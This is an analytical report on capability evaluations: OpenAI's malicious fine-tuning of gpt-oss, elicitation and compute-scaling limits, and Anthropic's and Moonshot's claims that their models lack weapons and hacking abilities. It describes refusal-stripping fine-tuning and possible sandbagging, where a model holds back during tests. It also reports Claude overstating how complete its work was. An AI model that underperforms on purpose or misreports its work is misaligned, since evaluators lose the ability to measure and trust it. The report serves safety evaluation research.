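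OpenAI calls the method *malicious fine-tuning*. One part of the training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while keeping the model's general ability. Another part used reinforcement learning to improve the model in a single field. OpenAI trained the biology version on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and the cybersecurity version on capture-the-flag exercises.

The imagined adversary has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It can collect relevant data but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

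The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards at that level. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking on biology.

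| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about creating biological threats | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Explaining why experiments failed | Worse | Significantly better |
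| Professional capture-the-flag exercises | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

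This conclusion combines a relative claim with an absolute one. The relative claim is that gpt-oss adds little to existing open-weight models. OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds, which strengthens the claim. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each add little and still become dangerous together.

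The absolute claim, that gpt-oss stayed below High capability, depends on how far below that level o3 was. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It notes that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all except the test of finding errors in protocols. When METR asked for clear criteria for High capability, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to High capability.

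### The argument from a stand-in adversary

OpenAI's researchers stood in for the adversary. If a stand-in at least as skilled and well funded as the real adversary fails, the adversary will probably fail too. Let S be the best score that an actor could get from the model, and let T be the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The argument is then:

*If S(adversary) ≤ S(stand-in) and S(stand-in) < T, then S(adversary) < T.*

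The inference is valid, but the first premise is false if the adversary has any advantage over the stand-in that matters, and the second may be false if the stand-in stopped before reaching its best score.

To make the first premise easier to check, Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends describing the adversary's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before the tests begin. OpenAI describes most of these at least partly, but doesn't specify the size of the adversary's team or how much time it has.

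Limited time may have been the main weakness of OpenAI's stand-in for an attacker. METR could only make recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, while an attacker can work on downloaded weights for years. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. By METR's count, these included five of the six most urgent, and OpenAI partly addressed the sixth, which concerned the criteria for High capability.

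A stand-in for a person answers only one of two questions about a model's hidden ability. Joshua Clymer separates them in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*:

- *Human-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what people could get from a model by retraining it or building tools around it.
- *Generalization-bounding elicitation* puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something it encounters in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour.

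Suppose a model does badly on hacking tests. A criminal group might spend six months building a scaffold that makes it succeed, which is the kind of risk human-bounding elicitation is meant to cover. The model might also have held back during the tests and work at full ability once it recognises a real company's network, even without anyone trying to elicit that ability. To cover this second case, evaluators also need a stand-in for the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the original might in use.

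OpenAI's experiment was mainly human-bounding. The malicious training might also have removed any tendency the model had to hold back, but the experiment was not a search for inputs that make it behave differently.

### What fine-tuning needs to bring out an ability

Fine-tuning can fail to reveal what a model can do. The Redwood Research post discusses three conditions for it to remove underperformance:

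1. The model must also underperform on the training tasks. If it holds back only on tasks unlike those in training, the training may leave that behaviour alone.
2. The training must reward better performance. Human demonstrators may be unable to show the model its own best strategy, and human graders may fail to recognise it. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did.
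3. The training must change the behaviour enough. This can require many examples, and reinforcement learning, as with the planted skills, works only if the model sometimes tries the successful strategy.

OpenAI's training only partly met these conditions. Wallace and colleagues say their data were relatively small in scale and did not fully cover the skills. The cybersecurity exercises included plenty of cryptography but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Training a model on cryptography exercises may not show how well it could learn to find such flaws.

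Fine-tuning must also supply any knowledge the model lacks. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous documents out of the original training data, and an adversary might gain more by training the model on such documents than by using reinforcement learning.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures on the cybersecurity tests to the model's weak general skills as an agent, not to a lack of cybersecurity skill. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. Better tools might compensate for some of these weaknesses, and Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolds among the reasons they may have underestimated the model. Its score of 0 percent on the simulated networks is therefore better evidence of what it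 can do with those tools than of what it could do with others.

They did try other methods. Having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, for example, produced only minor gains. They also estimated how far repeated attempts would help, using the formula

*share of exercises solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),*

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reasons. If p is 10 percent and the attempts are independent (α = 1), 14 attempts are enough to solve 75 percent of the exercises. If α is 0.5, it takes about 173. From the test results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 percent on the professional exercises. An attacker who searches published code for flaws could afford that many, they say, but one who has to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could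 not.

### Higher scores from an unchanged model

Two months after the release, researchers at NVIDIA got much better results from gpt-oss-120b without changing its weights. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, tested it on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Their method has four steps:

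1. The model writes many candidate programs for each part of a problem.
2. The researchers run the programs on test inputs and group those that give identical outputs.
3. The model compares representatives of the groups in pairs, and each group's rank depends on its number of wins.
4. The researchers submit programs from the best groups, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem.

With 50 candidates for each part, the model scored 332 out of 600. With 5,000, it scored 447, enough for a gold medal. The extra candidates helped only with a good way to choose among them. Random selection from the same 5,000 scored 300, and a method based on majority voting scored 314.

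This weakens one of OpenAI's null results. Wallace and colleagues had tested whether more computing would raise the biology scores. They had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most popular answer, which did not help. But majority voting also did badly in the programming contest, where another way of using the same candidate answers worked well. More computing may still help less in biology, because a model can test a program by running it but cannot test a laboratory procedure in the same way.

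The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how larger computing budgets affect models' performance on cyber tasks. It usually measures a budget in tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures.

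AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. AISI also built a simulated network called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model it tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

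Like the Project Naptime result, the cases in the table show how far a score can rise while the weights stay the same:

| Model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, programming contest | 50 candidates per part → 5,000 | 332 of 600 | 447 of 600 |
| gpt-oss-120b, same contest | Random choice from 5,000 candidates → ranking by comparison | 300 of 600 | 447 of 600 |
| A recent model, AISI cyber tasks | 2.5 million tokens → 50 million | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |

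Larger token budgets help on some benchmarks much more than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by an average of 11.7 percentage points, but scores barely changed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On the programming benchmark TerminalBench, going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points because the usual budget was already large.

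To judge whether a test has stopped too early, McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget:

*growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log10(2).*

Growth is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in the token budget would add at the current pace. If a model solves 40 percent of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43 percent with 50 million, its growth is about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues call growth below 1 point weak. An evaluator could stop raising the budget once growth falls below that level, but on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks all ten models were still above it at 50 million tokens.

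None of this shows how much the fine-tuned gpt-oss would gain on OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. AISI found that newer models make better use of large budgets, and that many models released before November 2025 stopped improving early. gpt-oss came out in August 2025, so it might gain little. The programming result is still a reason for doubt, because the same model can benefit greatly from computing that an evaluator did not think to use, or used badly.

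### Why released weights make the bound harder to keep

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as tools improve, and restrict access if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that releases the weights cannot recall downloaded copies or, as Zhang points out, monitor how people use them. A claim that a released model lacks a capability therefore has to cover every method of eliciting it that people invent while copies remain in use.

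The stand-in also has to compete with more people. According to the think tank CFG, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. The Redwood Research post argues that 100 full-time contractors could plausibly outperform all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and could keep up with them by reading the same published research. But a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community. If the contractors find a dangerous method a year after release, the developer can warn people but cannot withdraw the model.

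Legitimate work can also help an attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. An attacker with little money could then begin from the start-up's version. OpenAI's threat model excludes this case, and OpenAI did not ask METR to assess it.

Individuals can already afford large computing budgets. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. It found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. Suppose a model solves 20 percent of tasks with 10 million tokens and each doubling adds 4 points. If the trend continued, the model would reach 50 percent after seven and a half doublings, or about 1.8 billion tokens. At $60 per 50 million tokens, one such run would cost about $2,200, far less than the budget of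 the adversary OpenAI imagined. Token prices are also falling, so an attack that is too expensive when a model is released may become affordable later.

Despite these problems, malicious fine-tuning is still better than testing only the released version, because it tests some of the ways others could modify the model. In its advice on open-weight models, AISI notes that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot assess the risks of such modifications. A developer could strengthen the test by forecasting how far scores might rise over the following years and releasing the weights only if the forecast, with a margin for error, stays below the danger level. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High capability. They recommend research on models that resist harmful retraining and investment in making society more resilient.

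### How developers justify their elicitation

Most large AI developers have published a *safety framework*, a policy for how the company will assess and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them. One criterion is whether the company gives reasons to think its elicitation is at least as thorough as that of potential attackers. Another is whether it explains how it accounts for later improvements to a finished model, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds.

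| Company | Elicitation matches attackers | Accounts for later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| Meta | 50% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere, Magic, Naver, xAI | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI earned the highest score in the first column for describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no figures for money, time or computing. Outsiders need such figures to compare a company's testers with the attackers they are supposed to represent.

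The scores cover published commitments, so a company may test more or less thoroughly than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment. No company scored above 25 percent for having third parties vet its evaluation methods.

No company scored above 50 percent for dealing with later improvements, and half of them scored zero. Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. If a model on its own servers gives a worrying result, Microsoft can restrict access to it. It can't do that with weights it has already released, so it could only learn from the result what other people may already be able to do.

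## Anthropic's decisions on what Claude models cannot do

Anthropic has published claims that several generations of its Claude models lack certain capabilities. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it tests major models against capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards. It reports the results in a *system card*, a long document that accompanies each release. In 2026 it also began publishing *risk reports*, which assess all of its models together. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the models passed most of the automated tests that could have supported these claims, and Anthropic came to rely more on the judgment of experts and its own staff.

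### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The safeguards included better protection against theft of the model's weights and measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. The threshold for ASL-3 was whether a model could substantially help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

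Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 reports ten sets of tests, mostly in biology. In *uplift trials*, some participants planned a task with the model's help and others without it. Specialists also did *red teaming*, trying to get harmful help from the model. In other tests, the model did long planning tasks or answered questions about virology. In one uplift trial, participants who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who did not.

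Anthropic called the decision precautionary, since this evidence did not prove that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The company said that because scores had improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help such people. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

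This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model lacks a capability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A developer that adds safeguards unless the chance is below 5 percent would add them, even though the model probably lacks the capability. It would not add them if it acted only when the capability was more likely than not. Anthropic says its policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

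In the same decision, Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed protections stronger than ASL-3, though it no longer ruled out a need for ASL-3 itself.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them. A model has *CB-2* capabilities if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists currently needed to develop new weapons of this kind.

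Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It bases the CB-2 judgment largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model.

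Much of the evidence is therefore in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The automated biology tests gave these results:

| Test | Result that Anthropic would consider notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
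| Designing DNA fragments that pass a supplier's screening | Meets all criteria for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Better than three quarters of 57 skilled people | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble | Better than a specialised model | Exceeded |

Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on four of the five tests. Anthropic calls the last two tests, which concern CB-2, early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". A model that could replace a world-leading specialist should do well on them, but so might a model that could not. A low score would therefore have supported the claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace such a specialist, but a high score does not settle whether it can.

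The claim depends instead on tests with people. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. A 3 means the help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it was comparable to consulting a world-leading expert. The median rating in biology was 2. In chemistry, two experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

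When testing whether a model lacks a capability, the highest expert rating matters more than the median, because an expert who gives the model a 0 may have asked it poor questions. Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone, even for very experienced researchers.

In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. These two teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the three generalist teams beat one of them on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario.

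That result counts somewhat against the negative claim, since CB-2 is about replacing specialists, although defending a crop is a different task from developing a weapon. Five teams are also too few to settle the matter. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because of four weaknesses:

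- It recombined published ideas but rarely produced new ones, and tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it.
- It showed poor strategic judgment. It accepted weak questions as users framed them and offered overly optimistic plans until somebody challenged it.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found.
- It gave guesses without saying that they were uncertain, and its plans ignored limits on space and staff.

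The last three require a user who knows enough to notice the mistakes. Such a user would need the model less as a substitute for an expert.

Weak elicitation may have made the model look less capable than it is. Most participants used an earlier version without the usual safety training, because the released version might have refused to help. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were more pronounced in the earlier version. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but says the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence. Better prompts and tools reduced some of the failures, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort.

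### The claim about research staff

Anthropic also claims that Claude models have not crossed its threshold for *automated AI research*. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

The main evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace Anthropic's staff comes from the staff themselves, who used it extensively before its release and found that it was not close to doing so, especially for more senior staff. It often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, had reached the same conclusion. The September card for Opus 5.5 rates that model's research abilities at or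 slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, but still far from sufficient to replace staff.

Months of ordinary work cover more varied tasks than most benchmarks do. But the people judging the model also built it, and they usually ask it to help with their work rather than take it over. The card does not quote specific failures, so readers cannot judge whether better tools would fix them.

Anthropic tests for acceleration by looking for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said in August that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production software. The company also said its research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast.

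Nobody can observe how fast the research would have gone without AI, and a small change in that estimate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a company's research moves 2.6 times as fast as it did two years ago. If extra staff and computers alone would have made it 1.4 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.9, which is below the threshold. If they would have made it only 1.2 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of about 2.2, and the company has crossed the threshold.

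Anthropic also uses an index that combines many benchmark results. On this index, Mythos 5.1 lies above the long-run trend but roughly on the trend since Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. Anthropic concludes from this that progress shows no sign of further acceleration. But if progress had already sped up by the time of Mythos Preview, staying on the newer trend would not show that the pace is normal.

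### How the thresholds changed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on changes to both thresholds since the previous report. Anthropic made these changes in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its published version history, the revision on novel weapons dates from May 2026.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, the question for CB-2 was whether a model could significantly help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" (quoted by All Things How) with weapons that could do more damage than past events such as COVID-19. Under the new wording, the question is whether the model can take the place of a scarce expert.

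The research threshold has also risen. Anthropic's March 2025 policy distinguished the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. The current threshold still includes dramatic acceleration, but it now refers to replacing the entire research staff instead of automating entry-level work.

The new wording may describe the risk better. Almost any capable assistant helps a team of experts, and nobody can say exactly when that help becomes significant. Replacing a specialist is more definite, and it concerns what Anthropic considers the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Evaluators can also test for it, for example by comparing generalists who use the model with specialists.

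Critics can also see the revision as moving the threshold once tests could no longer show that models were below it. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but considered this much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That admission would have made it hard to say that the model was below the threshold as worded in April, but the new wording allowed Anthropic to admit that the model helped and still say that it did not replace an expert.

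The two statements do not match exactly, because the April wording also specified how much damage the weapons could do. The timing does not show why Anthropic changed the wording. Anthropic applied expanded biological safeguards to Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 although it placed none of them above CB-2, which weakens the suspicion that it changed the threshold to avoid having to apply safeguards. Still, a company that redefines a threshold while its models are near it could publish its conclusions under both wordings, so that readers would know whether the model or the definition had changed the result.

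The blogger Mowshowitz objects more generally, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" may therefore not mean the same thing in one system card as in the next.

### Deciding without proof that a capability is absent

A developer that cannot prove a model lacks a capability still has to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Anthropic combines three ways of making this decision.

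One approach is to leave a *safety margin* between the best result evaluators obtained and the level considered dangerous, large enough to allow for better elicitation. Mythos 5.1 has no margin on the automated virology tasks, where it scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80. On the experts' scale, the margin is one point, since the highest rating reported for Mythos 5.1 is 3 and a world-leading expert would be 4. Nobody knows how far better prompting or tools could raise that rating.

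A developer can also leave a margin for error in its safeguards. Anthropic did this by giving Mythos 5.1 stronger biological protections than it gave weaker models that it also treats as having CB-1 capabilities. If Anthropic's judgment about CB-2 is slightly wrong, those protections should still stop some misuse.

A developer can also assume that the capability is present, which is called a *precautionary classification*. Anthropic does this for CB-1, saying that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity for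 its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

The option is less useful for open-weight models such as gpt-oss, because people who download them can remove the safeguards. OpenAI had to argue instead that gpt-oss was below High capability.

A precautionary classification also makes the case for release depend on the safeguards, and the August Risk Report disclosed a serious failure in them. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that block conversations about biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis, says that the discovery led Anthropic to conclude that the risk from known weapons was higher than it had previously assessed.

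The third way is to cite a *demonstrated failure*, a weakness that evaluators have observed and that would stop the model from causing the harm. The argument has a simple form:

*Causing the harm requires ability X. The model lacks X. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.*

Finding that a model lacks an ability the task requires can be better evidence than a low score, because evaluators know why the model failed. If developing a new weapon requires original ideas and the model does not produce any, its excellent scores on other tasks matter less. But the finding that the model lacks this ability is itself a claim about what the model cannot do, and it also covers prompts, tools and partners that the evaluators did not try.

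The user may also supply what the model lacks. A team with good strategic judgment but little laboratory knowledge might not mind a model with the opposite strengths. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 partly allows for this, since it depends on whether the model can replace the scarce expert, not on whether it can work alone. The evidence would be stronger if evaluators showed that the failure persisted with different users and that their test could have detected a success. For example, they could give reviewers an unlabeled mixture of the model's ideas and original ideas from leading scientists. If the reviewers also found the scientists' ideas unoriginal, their verdict would be weak evidence that the model lacks originality.

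A model that is weak in one field may also not be weak in another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the successor to Mythos 5.1 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, so evaluators can no longer treat a lack of original ideas as a general limit of such models. A model can produce new results in theoretical physics and still have poor ideas in biology, where checking an idea often takes months in a laboratory, but evaluators have to demonstrate that weakness for each new model.

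### When easy tests saturate

A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer separates those with a dangerous capability from those without it. Anthropic has stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability on new models because recent ones beat the best human scores on many of the tests. It also plans to drop the DNA screening test because the grading can reject designs that might work and accept others that would not, so scores may be a poor measure of real success.

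Models usually reach top scores first on the short, cheap tests that developers can repeat on every model. When Anthropic introduced version 3 of its policy in early 2026, it said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing them did not show the risk was high either. Laboratory experiments would be more informative, but they take much longer, and developers may have released better models by the time the results arrive.

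Critics object that Anthropic's conclusions stay the same while the tests that supported them disappear. In February 2026, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* agreed with the release of that model but argued that Anthropic's way of making such decisions was breaking down. He welcomed how much the August Risk Report disclosed, but objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic keeps its conclusions despite conceding many of the points against them.

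Anthropic replies that the saturated tests were never sufficient evidence of danger, and that it has replaced them with better evidence from experts and its own researchers. In its August report, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low" but said it was less sure of this than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of acceleration.

This answers the charge that Anthropic ignores the problem, but Anthropic has not published a score or rating at which it would reverse its CB-2 decisions. Those decisions now depend on whether experts find the weaknesses severe enough. The 2025 threshold was easier to apply in one respect, because failing to rule out the danger was enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

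Deciding by comparison with an earlier model can also miss gradual gains in capability. Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, and each time finds only a modest improvement. If Mythos 5 was already less clearly below the threshold than earlier models, several modest improvements could take a later model across it without any single comparison revealing it. Evaluators can guard against this by also comparing each new model with the fixed threshold.

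### The position in November 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and again concluded that the model crossed neither the CB-2 threshold nor the automated research threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a planning exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios with the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so.

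Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But none of the submissions has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again found failures of judgment, such as citing studies of little relevance and overestimating how new a small variation was.

The time saved nearly doubled between models released seven weeks apart, which suggests rapid progress, but the feasibility scores suggest that the resulting plans would probably not work. Because CB-2 concerns replacing an expert, Anthropic gives more weight to the feasibility scores than to the time saved. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but he wants to know what result would have changed it, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

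He disputes the verdict on automated research. A few days before his review came out, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is just below Anthropic's threshold of 2, but the company may have crossed it, since the range extends to 3. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, that uncertainty would be a reason to treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic now treats it as not crossed unless there is a clear and sustained doubling.

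### What outside evaluators can check

Anthropic says outside testing was consistent with its conclusions about automated research in Opus 5.5. METR (2026) did some of that testing, using five tasks and 10 business days of access to the model. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR says its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its agreement supports Anthropic's conclusions less strongly than the word "consistent" might suggest.

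An evaluator can learn more from internal evidence. When METR reviewed the February 2026 Risk Report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has since questioned the methodology of the risk reports.

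In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

This kind of access is especially useful for checking the claim about research staff, because much of the evidence is private. Evaluators inside the company could compare the redacted measures of acceleration with the published summary, read the examples of failure that the system cards leave out, and ask researchers how much work they delegate to Claude. They could also look for evidence that Anthropic had but did not mention.

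They would have more trouble checking the claim about novel weapons. METR specialises in AI research and autonomy, so judging whether a biological plan is original or feasible would require other experts. Evaluators could confirm that Anthropic reported its experts' ratings accurately, but somebody would have to try other methods to find out whether those experts had brought out the model's full ability.

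## Models trained without dangerous material

Developers can also support a claim that a model lacks a capability with evidence about how they trained it. If nothing in the training data describes a procedure, the model cannot have memorised it, and this conclusion doesn't depend on how well evaluators test the model. The model may still be able to work out the procedure for itself, depending on the kind of capability.

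### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general coding tasks. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

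*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how its model learned to exploit software flaws. The model got steadily better at this as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content mixed into general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning.

To measure the effect of removing the material, Moonshot used an internal test of exploit development, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing while the usual defences are on. A version trained with the material left in solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot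 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model's improvement over K3 was still about five sixths of the other version's (47.7 versus 57.2 percentage points). An attacker might also make up the difference with more attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would need five attempts instead of three to match the other version's 90.5 percent pass rate. It would probably need more in practice, because repeated attempts at a hard task tend to fail for the same reason.

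Moonshot claims only that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, not that it is unable to hack. An outside test is consistent with this claim. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, performed about equally on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the institute's hardest one. K3.1 Pro was also the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, so its training history cannot support an argument that it is unable to carry out cyberattacks.

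### How general coding skill fills the gap

To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, write its own program and correct it when it fails. It practises all these skills when it fixes ordinary bugs. For example, a programmer repairing a crash usually begins by finding an input that causes it, and an attacker may begin the same way. Moonshot could remove training material labelled as security, but it could not remove these skills without making the model worse at programming.

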